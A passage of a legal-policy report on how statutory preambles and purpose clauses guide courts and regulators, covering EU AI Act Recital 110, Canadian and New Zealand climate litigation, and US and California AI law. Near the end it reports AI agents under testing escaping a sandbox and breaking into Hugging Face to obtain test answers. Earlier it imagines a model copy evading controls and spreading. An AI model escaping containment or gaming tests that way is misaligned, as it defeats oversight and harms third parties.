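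The Commission won the Amazon case but has also appealed. It argues that Amazon should not have been allowed to challenge the act's general provisions while contesting its own designation, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission succeeds, companies may find it harder to challenge such laws, and courts may have fewer chances to explain what systemic risk means.

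### What Recital 110 could settle

The two acts put their explanations of systemic risk in different places.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | None | Article 3(65) |
| List of risks | Article 34(1), an operative provision | Recital 110 |
| Numerical threshold | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | More than 10^25 operations in training |
| Effect of crossing it | The Commission designates the platform | The act presumes systemic risk, but the provider may argue otherwise |

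The AI Act defines systemic risk, so a court could not simply take a definition from Recital 110, as the General Court did with Recital 76. It would have to start with Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) questions whether large-scale manipulation, discrimination or hallucination (a model's confident false statements) can be specific to the most advanced models. Smaller models do these things too. A similar doubt could arise about weapons. Suppose a company finds that its new frontier model can guide a novice through most of the work of growing a dangerous virus, and that an older, smaller model could already help with a few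 steps. The company might argue that biological risk is not specific to advanced models, so Article 55 does not require it to reduce that risk.

"Specific to" could mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk, or it could refer to the additional danger that their greater abilities create. Recital 110 supports the second reading. It lists biological risks and states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". A risk that increases with capability may already exist, at a lower level, in weaker models. On this reading, the company must deal with the extra help that its new model gives. The article's wording allows this reading, so a court could adopt it without breaking the rule in Deutsches Milch-Kontor.

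The same argument works less well for discrimination. If an older model rejects job applicants from a minority as often as the new one does, the new model's greater capability has not added to the risk. Recital 110 lists discrimination, but a court might still struggle to fit this case within the words "specific to". The new model's reach could make a difference if far more employers used it.

The definition also requires that a risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain of companies and products that use a model. Suppose a company has released a model in the EU, and a copy on the company's own servers evades its controls and spreads to other computers. The company could argue that no customer's product was involved. The Commission could cite Recital 110, which states that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model", and argue that the value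 chain begins with the developer. This reading is reasonable, but less certain than in the virus case.

#### What it could not extend

Suppose a university releases a specialised model that designs proteins but cannot write an essay or answer a legal question. A terrorist could use it to make a toxin more deadly. Recital 110 accurately describes this danger when it refers to models that lower the barriers to biological weapons. But the duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and this model is not general-purpose. If a court applied those duties to the university anyway, it would be departing from the article, which is not allowed under Nilsson.

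*Recital 111* describes the Commission's power to designate models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the computing threshold. The Commission can use this power to reach a smaller model, but only if the model is general-purpose. Only the legislature could bring specialised biological models under Article 55, by amending the law.

A similar limit applies to models that companies never release. The AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. If a company outside Europe trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research, Recital 110's reference to the "entire lifecycle" would not bring the company within the Act.

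### Does the concept preserve uncertainty?

Carey, a legal researcher at Stockholm University, thinks the AI Act's concept of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it resolves. Lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT, when they knew little about the harm such models might do. In his view, they wrote their uncertainty permanently into the law instead of settling what they were worried about.

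Carey begins with the tests for identifying a risky model. The act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard moves whenever those models improve. He also objects, as Newsom did in his veto message, that a computing threshold measures the computation used in training rather than the danger. Carey calls such tests "empty" formulas, a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, because they give the impression that a question has been settled while leaving the decision for later.

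Carey expects the developers to have too much influence over that decision, because they assess their own models and help to write the voluntary Code of Practice that supplies much of the detail. He fears that they will concentrate on risks they can measure with technical tests. He notes that the third draft of the code moved risks to fundamental rights from the main list to a list of other risks that developers might consider.

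His remaining objection is that Article 55 applies to the company that provides a risky model, but harm usually occurs through a product that someone has built with it. Unless the product falls into a high-risk category, its maker may have to do little more than label AI-generated content. Recital 110 recognises that a model's access to tools and its control of physical systems can add to the danger, but it cannot impose duties on the makers of those tools and systems.

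Carey's criticism of the computing threshold is persuasive, and Recital 111 partly supports it by describing computation as an approximation of capability and stating that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time. His claim that the act does not show which risks it aims to prevent is weaker, because he does not discuss Recital 110, which names quite specific dangers. A company that has read the recital may not know exactly how much biological risk is acceptable, but it can hardly claim that it did not know biological risk was relevant.

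There is also a good case for leaving the category open. A detailed list commits lawmakers to the science of the year they write it. In Carey's example, the EU regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, expecting this to protect stocks. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to keep catching the larger fish, which were more likely to produce large offspring. Carey uses the example to show how law depends on uncertain science, but it also shows the drawback of writing that science into a fixed rule. He acknowledges that detailed rules can stop regulators from adapting, and he does not argue that general-purpose AI should go unregulated.

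An open category gives companies a less predictable duty than California's closed list does, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching it. The Zalando judgment suggests that EU courts will tolerate some vagueness in a law that has to cover many kinds of business. They might be less tolerant if the Commission fined a company for failing to assess a risk that appeared in neither the articles nor the recitals.

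The Digital Services Act offers a compromise. It lists risks in an article, so the Commission does not need a recital to show that a platform must assess them, and the word "include" may leave room for others. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. If Article 3(65) of the AI Act had listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in the same way, the company with the virus-growing model could not have disputed that biological risk was covered.

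## Preambles in Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom

Courts in Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom, like EU courts, read prefatory text as part of a statute's context from the start. The closest precedents for naming a global-scale risk in a statute are climate laws in Canada and New Zealand that refer to a danger to the whole world. Litigants in both countries have gone to the highest court over the laws' meaning or validity.

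### The basic rules

| Country | Source of the rule | What a court does |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Interpretation Act, section 13 | Reads the preamble as part of the enactment, to help explain its "purport and object" |
| New Zealand | Legislation Act 2019, section 10 | Finds the meaning from the text, in the light of its purpose and context, and treats a preamble as one of the indications in the text |
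| Australia | Acts Interpretation Act 1901, section 15AA | Prefers the reading that would best achieve the act's purpose, whether or not the act states one |
| United Kingdom | Attorney-General v Prince Ernest Augustus of Hanover (1957) | Reads the preamble as context, but follows clear enacted words if the two conflict |

The British case concerned an act of 1705 that naturalised Princess Sophia of Hanover, who was next in line to the English throne, and all her descendants "born or hereafter to be born". Prince Ernest Augustus, a descendant born in 1914, claimed to be a British subject. The Attorney General argued that the preamble, which gave a reason for naturalising Sophia and her descendants in Queen Anne's lifetime, limited the act to people born before Anne died. Viscount Simonds, in the House of Lords, thought that nobody should claim to understand part of a statute before reading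 the whole, so he consulted the preamble before deciding whether the enacted words were clear. He found them clear, and the prince won.

Australia's rule, section 15AA, sounds the strongest because it tells judges to look for the reading that best achieves the purpose. Chief Justice Murray Gleeson explained its limits in Carr v Western Australia (2007). He wrote that few statutes pursue one purpose at all costs, and that nobody thinks a court should interpret every line of a tax act to raise the most revenue. Section 15AA would therefore not settle a conflict between safety and innovation in an AI statute.

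### Canada's carbon price

The Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act of 2018 set a minimum price on carbon emissions across Canada. In provinces whose own pricing was missing or too weak, it put a charge on fuel and created a separate scheme for heavy industry. In the preamble, Parliament described emissions as "an unprecedented risk" to the environment, to health and safety and to prosperity. Parliament also mentioned floods, heat waves and thawing permafrost, and Canada's commitments under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Near the end, it cited the narrower problem that some provinces had no carbon price or a weak one.

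Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta considered the federal carbon pricing law an intrusion on provincial powers. Each asked its court of appeal for an opinion, a procedure called a reference, and the three courts disagreed. In *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act*, the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether carbon pricing is a matter of national concern, which Parliament may regulate under its power to legislate for "peace, order and good government".

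#### What the preamble did

A Canadian court begins such a case by identifying the law's true subject, known as its "pith and substance". The choice of subject can decide the outcome. If the subject had been greenhouse gas emissions in general, upholding the law might have let Parliament regulate how people heat their homes, farm and drive. Chief Justice Richard Wagner, writing for six of the nine judges, defined the subject as "establishing minimum national standards of GHG price stringency to reduce GHG emissions".

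He based that definition partly on the act's long and short titles, preamble, and references to climate treaties and a national climate plan, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Yes, the Federal Government Can Put a Price on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2021). A law firm's summary, Torys' *Supreme Court upholds Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), adds that he identified some provinces' failure to price emissions as the problem behind the law.

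The preamble's description of climate danger cannot have contributed much to such a narrow definition. The sentences on pricing and on the provinces that lagged behind were more useful, because they showed that Parliament had chosen one tool to fill one gap. A preamble that described only the danger would have fitted the provinces' broader account of the law at least as well as the narrow one.

#### What outside evidence did

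Wagner also used evidence from outside the statute. Langlois, another law firm, mentions Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates) and the minutes of parliamentary committees. The judges needed such evidence even more when they next asked whether the provinces could deal with the problem themselves. Wagner pointed out that between 2005 and 2016, increased emissions in Alberta and Saskatchewan had mostly offset Ontario's cuts. The emissions records were evidence that one province's inaction undermines the efforts of the others, which Parliament could only assert in a preamble.

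*Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test*, by Bankes, Leach and Olszynski, quotes Wagner's opening statement that the factual background was "uncontested" and that climate change poses "a grave threat to humanity's future". Later in the judgment he called it "an existential threat to human life", which is stronger than anything in the preamble. Because the facts were uncontested, the court never had to decide how far to trust Parliament's account of the risk. An AI company that challenged a statute on frontier models would be much less likely to concede the risk.

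#### The dissents

None of the three judges who disagreed with the result doubted the danger of climate change. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2021), Justice Suzanne Côté accepted that carbon pricing could be a matter of national concern but found the act unconstitutional as drafted because it gave the cabinet too much power to decide who would pay and how much.

Justice Russell Brown rejected the majority's description of the subject. In his view, "minimum national standards" meant only that Parliament had acted, not what it had acted on, and the phrase could make almost any provincial subject appear national. Justice Malcolm Rowe agreed and added that national concern should be a last resort for matters that fall under no other power.

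Côté's concern about the cabinet proved relevant in 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney's government ended the consumer fuel charge from 1 April by regulation, without waiting for Parliament to amend the act. The preamble still described an unprecedented risk, but it did not affect whether the cabinet could set the charge to zero.

A court reviewing whether Parliament could enact an AI statute would also start by identifying the statute's true subject. Suppose Parliament required safety tests for frontier models, and the preamble mentioned only engineered pandemics and loss of control. A province could argue that the statute was really about software safety, which is largely a provincial matter. Parliament's case would be stronger if the preamble also explained that a model released in a province with no testing rules can harm people in every other province. Canada's last major AI proposal,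 the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, relied on a different power. Its purpose clause referred to international and interprovincial trade in AI systems, and to conduct that might seriously harm individuals.

### New Zealand's 1.5°C purpose

In Canada the preamble helped defend a law, while in New Zealand campaigners tried to use a purpose clause to make the government do more.

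New Zealand's Climate Change Response Act 2002 requires the government to set emissions budgets, which limit the country's greenhouse gas emissions over periods of about five years. A 2019 amendment added a 2050 target of net zero for most gases and a smaller cut for methane from farming and waste. It also added section 5W, which states the purpose of the budgets. The Minister must set them with a view to meeting the 2050 target and "contributing to the global effort under ..." to keep warming to 1.5°C. James Shaw, the minister in charge of the bill, told Parliament that New Zealand was, as far as he knew, the first country to put the 1.5°C goal in primary legislation.

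In 2021 the Climate Change Commission, an independent public body, advised the Minister on the first three budgets, and he largely accepted its figures. Lawyers for Climate Action, a group that wants stronger climate policy, then asked the courts to declare the advice and the Minister's decisions unlawful, and to make him reconsider the second and third budgets.

#### The argument for a binding standard

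The group argued that contributing to a goal means helping to bring it about, so a budget that did not help enough would be unlawful. It accepted that no single figure was correct, but claimed that some budgets were clearly too weak and that a court could identify them by starting from the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In the IPCC's scenarios for 1.5°C, the world's net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about half between 2010 and 2030. The group calculated that New Zealand's would rise over the same period, though the Commission, which counted forests differently, calculated a fall.

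Its main precedent was Trans-Tasman Resources v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board (2021), in which a company wanted to mine iron sand from the seabed. The governing statute listed factors for officials to weigh, but its purpose section included protecting the environment from pollution "by regulating or prohibiting" harmful discharges. Three of the five Supreme Court judges held that this purpose had operative force, so officials had to refuse permission if regulation could not protect the environment from pollution, regardless of the other factors. New Zealand lawyers call such a limit a "bottom line".

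#### Three courts

The High Court of New Zealand (2022) accepted part of the argument. The judge agreed that the 1.5°C goal was a purpose separate from the 2050 target. Two countries can both reach net zero in 2050, but the one that cuts early will have emitted much less by then. But she refused to treat the purpose as an enforceable duty, because the words "contribute to" suggested an "aspiration". The Commission had to weigh the factors listed elsewhere in the act, including economic effects and available technology, with the goal in mind.

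The group appealed and lost again. In *Lawyers for Climate Action NZ Inc v Climate Change Commission* (2025), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand gave the purpose more weight than the High Court had, calling it "of central importance" and adding that officials could not downplay it. The court relied partly on section 3(2), which requires anyone exercising a power under the act to do so consistently with its purpose. (English courts infer a similar limit on ministers, under *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968).) But the court distinguished the seabed case, because an official can decide whether a discharge would leave the sea unprotected, whereas neither the Paris Agreement nor the act specifies how much New Zealand must contribute to a global goal or how to calculate that contribution.

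The judges also explained why net emissions might rise despite efforts to cut them. New Zealanders planted many trees in the 1990s, and foresters usually fell them after about 28 years. When many trees reach that age at once, the country's forests absorb less carbon, so net emissions can rise even if factories and drivers are emitting less.

On 22 December 2025, the Supreme Court of New Zealand ended *Lawyers for Climate Action NZ v Climate Change Commission* by refusing permission for a further appeal. The three judges did not consider the bottom-line argument "tenable", given the "generalised terms" of section 5W. Two of them, Justices Ellen France and Joe Williams, had disagreed in the seabed case about how much force a strongly worded purpose should have, but they agreed that this one was too vague to support the argument.

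Depending on its wording, an AI statute's purpose clause might or might not bind the regulator. If the purpose were "to contribute to global efforts to reduce catastrophic risk from AI", a regulator that approved a dangerous model could argue that the statute did not require any particular contribution. If the purpose were instead "to protect the public from mass casualties by regulating or prohibiting the release of frontier models", and the regulator had to weigh certain factors "in order to achieve" that purpose, a New Zealand court might hold that the regulator must refuse any release it could not make safe, even if the legislature had meant the clause only to introduce the subject.

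#### What the words did achieve

The purpose clause affected the Commission's work, although it did not decide the case. During consultation on the draft advice, people asked how the budgets could be compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Commission added a chapter comparing its budgets with the IPCC's scenarios for each gas. The Court of Appeal later cited that chapter as evidence that the Commission had understood its task.

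In another appeal that year, Movement v Waka Kotahi, campaigners challenged the national transport agency under the Land Transport Management Act, whose purpose doesn't name a climate goal. The Court of Appeal held that the act's purpose permitted the agency to consider the government's climate objectives but did not require it to, according to Simpson Grierson's *Judicial review dismissed as Court backs decision-maker discretion on climate*. The two statutes differ in other ways, and the climate act's effect depends partly on section 3(2). Still, the comparison supports naming catastrophic risk, because officials would then have to consider it, whereas a broad purpose such as "safety" may leave them free to ignore it.

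An operative duty can require more than a general aim. In October 2026 Australia's High Court ruled three to two against the approval of a coal mine expansion in New South Wales, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s top court puts fossil fuel developers on notice*. A state planning rule required officials to consider conditions that would minimise emissions "to the greatest extent practicable", including emissions from customers who burn the coal overseas. Because this requirement was explicit, the campaigners did not have to derive a duty from a general aim.

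A similar dispute has begun in Canada under the Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act. In Maltais v Minister of Environment (2026), the applicants want a court to make the Minister amend a plan that, they argue, can no longer meet the 2030 target. Under the relevant section, the Minister "may" amend the plan. The government failed to have the case dismissed at the outset, according to Mondaq's *Attorney General Of Canada Fails To Land Knockout Punch*. The applicants had argued that a court must fully interpret the act before deciding that "may" leaves the Minister free to do nothing. A statement of purpose could support that argument, but the applicants must still connect it to a power in the act.

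#### What Parliament did next

New Zealand's government has since proposed to delete the words the case depended on. Clause 16 of the *Climate Change Response Amendment Bill*, introduced in July 2026, would remove the 1.5°C goal from section 5W and leave the 2050 target as the aim of the budgets. Russell McVeagh noted in *Climate Change Response Amendment Bill introduced* that Parliament was due to rise on 24 September, before the November election, which left little time to pass the bill.

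The deletion would matter more because Parliament has already loosened the 2050 target that would remain. An act that received royal assent in December 2025, a week before the Supreme Court's decision, changed the methane part of that target (New Zealand Parliament, *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Bill*, 2026). Campaigners can currently use the 1.5°C goal in section 5W to argue that meeting the 2050 target is not enough. After the deletion, that argument would have to rest on section 3, the purpose section for the whole act. The bill would keep the goal there but add that climate policies should be "efficient and effective". Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Changes announced to the Climate Change Response Act 2002* called that addition "a material change to the framing of the Act".

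Both sides therefore seem to think the purpose clauses are worth contesting, even after three courts declined to enforce one as a standard. The government would have had little reason to remove the 1.5°C purpose if it had considered the clause harmless.

Parliament has also amended the same act to protect companies from lawsuits over the effects of their emissions. The amendment passed in August 2026 by 67 votes to 53, according to CNA's *New Zealand blocks lawsuits against firms over climate harm* (2026). A claimant could hardly overcome the amendment by citing the act's aim of limiting warming, because the amendment is a clear operative rule.

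### How far the climate analogy holds

Climate change and AI catastrophe both involve harm that crosses borders. Wagner accepted that the effects of emissions have no connection to where the emissions occur, and that no province or country can solve the problem alone. Much the same is true of a pathogen designed with an AI model, or of a model that copies itself onto computers abroad. A legislature could say so in a preamble to explain why it is regulating activity whose victims may live elsewhere, or why a national law is necessary.

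Timing is also uncertain for both climate change and AI catastrophe. The New Zealand High Court quoted an IPCC estimate that the world could emit about 580 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Uncertainty about how the climate responds could move the date for reaching net zero by 15 to 20 years in either direction. The courts did not treat this as a reason to wait. A legislature that cannot say when an AI catastrophe might happen faces a similar uncertainty, so its position is less unusual than its critics may suggest.

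The analogy is much weaker on measurement. Countries that belong to the UN climate convention publish inventories of their emissions using agreed methods, and New Zealand's cover every year since 1990. The Court of Appeal thought the inventory was not "anywhere near perfect in measurement", and the parties put the country's net emissions for 2010 at either 48.6 or 64 million tonnes, depending on how they counted forests, but they were disputing how to count the same thing. Nobody can measure in comparable units how much a particular model adds to the risk of a pandemic. The computation used in training can be measured, but it is closer to the size of a factory than to its emissions.

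AI also lacks a scientific process as well established as that of the IPCC, which dates from 1988 and produces reports whose summaries governments approve line by line. The nearest equivalent, the International AI Safety Report, first appeared in full in January 2025. It reviews research on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but records wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. A court could use the report as evidence that serious researchers consider the danger real, but could not take a figure from it the way Lawyers for Climate Action tried to take one from the IPCC.

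Given this difference, drafters should be modest about what a purpose clause can do. The New Zealand clause contained a numerical target that almost every government had endorsed in a treaty, and scientists had calculated what the world would have to do to meet it. The courts still could not derive a binding standard for one country. A clause about "catastrophic risk from AI", with no number or treaty behind it, would give courts less basis for setting a standard.

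In one respect, though, AI may be easier for courts than climate change. The New Zealand courts could not say what share of a global effort belonged to a small country, because warming comes from everyone's emissions together. An AI catastrophe might come from a single model, whose developer could have tested it or kept it secure. In that case, a court interpreting the developer's duty would not need to divide responsibility among nearly 200 countries. It would still need to know how much risk the legislature was willing to accept, which it could not learn from the climate cases or from a sentence about mass casualties.

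### The UK's Online Safety Act

British drafters are generally wary of purpose clauses, and British statutes seldom begin with one, but the Online Safety Act 2023 does. The act requires social media companies, search engines and some other online services to assess and reduce certain risks to their users. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. The bill had no purpose clause until the government added one in the House of Lords, after members asked for it.

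Section 1 gives the act "the general purpose" of making regulated internet services safer for individuals in the United Kingdom. It then describes the main duties "in broad terms" and lists their aims. Services should be "safe by design", give children more protection than adults, protect free expression and privacy, and be transparent and accountable.

Suppose a video site's recommendation system keeps showing teenagers clips that encourage self-harm, and the company deletes each clip when someone complains. The company might argue that prompt deletion is enough. Ofcom could reply that a service which relies on complaints is not safe by design. Section 1 would support that reply, but Ofcom would not need to rely on section 1, because the act's duties on children's safety already cover the design of services and their algorithms. Section 1's aims are also harder to apply when they conflict,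 for instance if the safest design required the company to read private messages.

No court appears to have decided a case on the basis of section 1 so far. The best-known challenge under the act, Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025), depended on Schedule 11, a much more specific provision. The charity that runs Wikipedia objected to regulations that might place the site in the most heavily regulated category. Schedule 11 required the minister, when setting the thresholds, to take into account how a service's number of users and its functions affect how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads. The High Court examined whether the minister had done so and dismissed the claim. Section 1 could have helped either side, since its general purpose includes both safety and free expression.

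If a drafter copied section 1 into an AI statute and changed "internet services" to "AI models", the clause would cover catastrophic risk without mentioning it. A model that helped someone kill thousands of people in Britain would plainly make its use less safe for individuals there. But the clause would not distinguish that danger from a chatbot's bad dietary advice, so it would give a court no reason to read a testing duty more strictly for one than for the other. It would also be a poor basis for extending an ambiguous duty to a model that endangered only people abroad.

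## How a stated purpose directs and limits the regulator

Officials usually have to interpret a purpose clause long before a judge does. Ofcom has to interpret section 1 of the Online Safety Act whenever it writes a code of practice or chooses a service to investigate. Other agencies use purpose clauses to write guidance and turn down requests, and few of those decisions reach a court.

### Discretion must serve the statute

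In the 1960s, English dairy farmers had to sell their milk to the Milk Marketing Board, which paid a different price in each region. Farmers in the south-east complained that the Board's prices did not reflect how cheaply their milk could reach London. Under the Agricultural Marketing Act 1958, a committee would investigate such a complaint if the minister "so directs". He refused to direct an investigation, partly because people would expect him to act if the committee agreed with the farmers.

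In Padfield v Minister of Agriculture (1968), the House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Reid reasoned that Parliament must have given the minister discretion so that he would use it to promote the "policy and objects" of the act, which a court can work out by reading the act as a whole. Avoiding political embarrassment was not one of those objects. The farmers gained little, because the government declined to change the prices even after the committee upheld their complaint.

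The judges in Padfield had to infer the policy from the act's other provisions. A purpose clause makes it easier to argue that a regulator has departed from that policy. Suppose an AI statute lets a regulator exempt developers from safety testing, and its stated purpose is "to reduce the risk of mass casualties from frontier models". If the regulator exempts a company because the company has promised to build a data centre nearby, a rival or a campaign group would have a strong case against the exemption. The case would be much weaker if the clause added "and to attract investment". Under either version, a court would leave the regulator free to choose between two tests that both serve safety.

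### Purpose and delegated power in the United States

In the United States, a company may argue that Congress could not give an agency the power it claims. When Congress lets an agency fill in the details of a law, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, describe this test as lenient in practice, but note that specific guidance from Congress makes a statute safer from such a challenge.

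A declared purpose supplied some of that guidance in Gundy v. United States (2019). A 2006 act required sex offenders to register, but left the Attorney General to "specify the applicability" of the requirement to the roughly half a million people convicted before the act. One of them, Herman Gundy, appealed his conviction for failing to register, arguing that Congress had let the Attorney General decide whom a criminal law covered.

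Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, began with the act's declaration of purpose, in which Congress said it was establishing a "comprehensive" national registration system. She read this together with the definition of a sex offender and the act's history, and concluded that the Attorney General had to register the earlier offenders as soon as feasible and could decide only practical questions, such as timing. His power was valid because the purpose limited it in this way.

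Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, found no such instruction in the act and did not think a general declaration could supply one. Justice Samuel Alito provided the fifth vote to uphold the conviction, but he did not join Kagan's opinion and said he was willing to reconsider the lenient test. Her use of the purpose is therefore persuasive authority that does not bind other courts.

Congress listed principles for a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and instructed the Federal Communications Commission that it "shall base" its policies on them. Six Supreme Court justices upheld the fund in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). A similar instruction in an AI statute would give the stated aims much more force than they would have if no operative provision mentioned them.

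#### After Chevron

From 1984, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive. If Congress has expressly given an agency discretion, for instance to define a term, the court checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly.

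An AI statute might require companies to report a "dangerous incident" without defining the phrase. Before 2024, a federal agency could choose a broad reading and cite the purpose clause to show that its choice was reasonable. Now it has to persuade a judge that the broad reading is the best one. A precise purpose clause is therefore more useful than before, because the judge can weigh it directly as evidence, but an agency with only a vague one has less freedom than it had. A legislature that wants the agency to decide should authorise it to add kinds of incident by rule, and can use the purpose clause to limit those rules.

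A purpose clause alone would probably not justify a very ambitious rule. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think defining "frontier AI" could plausibly be such a matter.

Loper Bright does not control how state courts treat state agencies. In Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization (1998), the California Supreme Court held that the weight courts give an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances, including the agency's expertise and consistency.

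### Changing which models a statute covers

The computing thresholds that legislatures use to identify frontier models go out of date. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Some dangerous models may also fall below the threshold. For example, developers can use distillation to train a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost.

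Someone therefore has to update the threshold, but legislators worry that an agency with that power might use a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) proposed a purpose clause to limit such updates in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their April 2025 comments to the working group. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, but gave the proposal as their own view. Under their sample clause, an update could cover only models that were the most capable so far in one or more domains, or that "materially and substantially" raised the risk of a specified harm. Another version would direct the regulator to aim to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk to public health and safety.

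The word "or" makes the first version looser than it looks. A regulator could include the world's best model for composing music, even if it endangered nobody, because it is the most advanced in one domain. Replacing "or" with "and" would exclude the music model, but it would also exclude a distilled model that is dangerous without being the best at anything. The second version handles both cases better, although "should aim to" leaves the regulator considerable freedom. Besides the purpose clause, Arnold and Bernardo recommended periodic reviews on a predictable timetable, set criteria, public input, and enough staff and expertise to carry out the reviews.

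#### The purposes of California's chapter

California's legislature adopted part of this approach in section 22757.14 of SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must assess developments "relevant to the purposes of this chapter" and recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Since the chapter has no purpose clause, the department has to rely on the act's uncodified findings, which support more than one reading of those purposes.

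The aims in findings (o) and (p) are to address catastrophic risk and create transparency. Finding (k) describes a need to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, describes the aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy.

The choice of purpose could affect what a department recommends. Suppose that in 2027 a model could help a novice make a pathogen. By 2030 it is no less dangerous, but 200 other models are more advanced. A department concerned with catastrophic risk would want to keep the model covered by the law, while one concerned with tracking the most advanced models would let it drop out.

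The wording of section 22757.14 mostly suggests that the chapter is about frontier models rather than catastrophic risk. It calls for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a company know in advance whether the law covers it. The chapter's unstated purposes matter more if Congress adopts its own definition, because the department must then align its recommendation with the federal definition, but only as far as that is "consistent with the purposes of this chapter". A federal threshold of 10^27 operations might fit the chapter if its purpose is to regulate frontier models, but undermine it if its purpose is to address catastrophic risk.

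The department can only advise the legislature, so a poor guess about the purposes would not change anyone's duties by itself.

#### The Commission's power

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it do so through delegated acts, which are binding rules that supplement or amend a law. It can use them when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make changes necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

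Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the legislature to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power it delegates to the Commission, and to keep the essential elements of the law for itself. The EU courts can also annul an act for misuse of powers, the closest European equivalent of Padfield. If the Commission raised the threshold to help a favoured European developer escape regulation, the stated aim of reflecting the state of the art would count against the decision.

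But that aim is technical. If training became ten times more efficient, the Commission could lower the threshold because developers would need less computation to reach the same capability, or raise it because the best models had improved. Article 51(3) does not specify which, so the Commission would have to consider what the rules on systemic risk are for, and Recital 110 would be a natural place to look.

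### From Recital 110 to the Code of Practice

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, has already turned much of Recital 110 of the AI Act into practical instructions. Under Article 56, the Office is to encourage codes of practice that identify the type and nature of systemic risks. Independent experts appointed by the Office drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

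Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match dangers in Recital 110. Harmful manipulation overlaps with the recital's reference to disinformation. Discrimination and harm to privacy are in the recital but not among the four, though companies must still look for other systemic risks.

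The code is voluntary, but according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, regard it as adequate for demonstrating compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show that it complies another way. In practice, a developer that ignored biological risk would have a problem with the regulator well before a court interpreted Recital 110.

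The recital bound no one. It mainly influenced the drafters by giving them an agreed list of dangers to start from as they carried out the task set by Article 56. They narrowed that list, so a legislature that names ten dangers in a preamble should expect a regulator with limited staff to concentrate on a few.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. AI agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, escaped through an unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), nobody appears to have told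 them to do so.

No one is known to have been physically injured, and the known financial damage was limited. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily. Lawyers still disagree about whether it had to report the breach to a regulator.

#### A literal reading of the EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025) that leads to one of four harms. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

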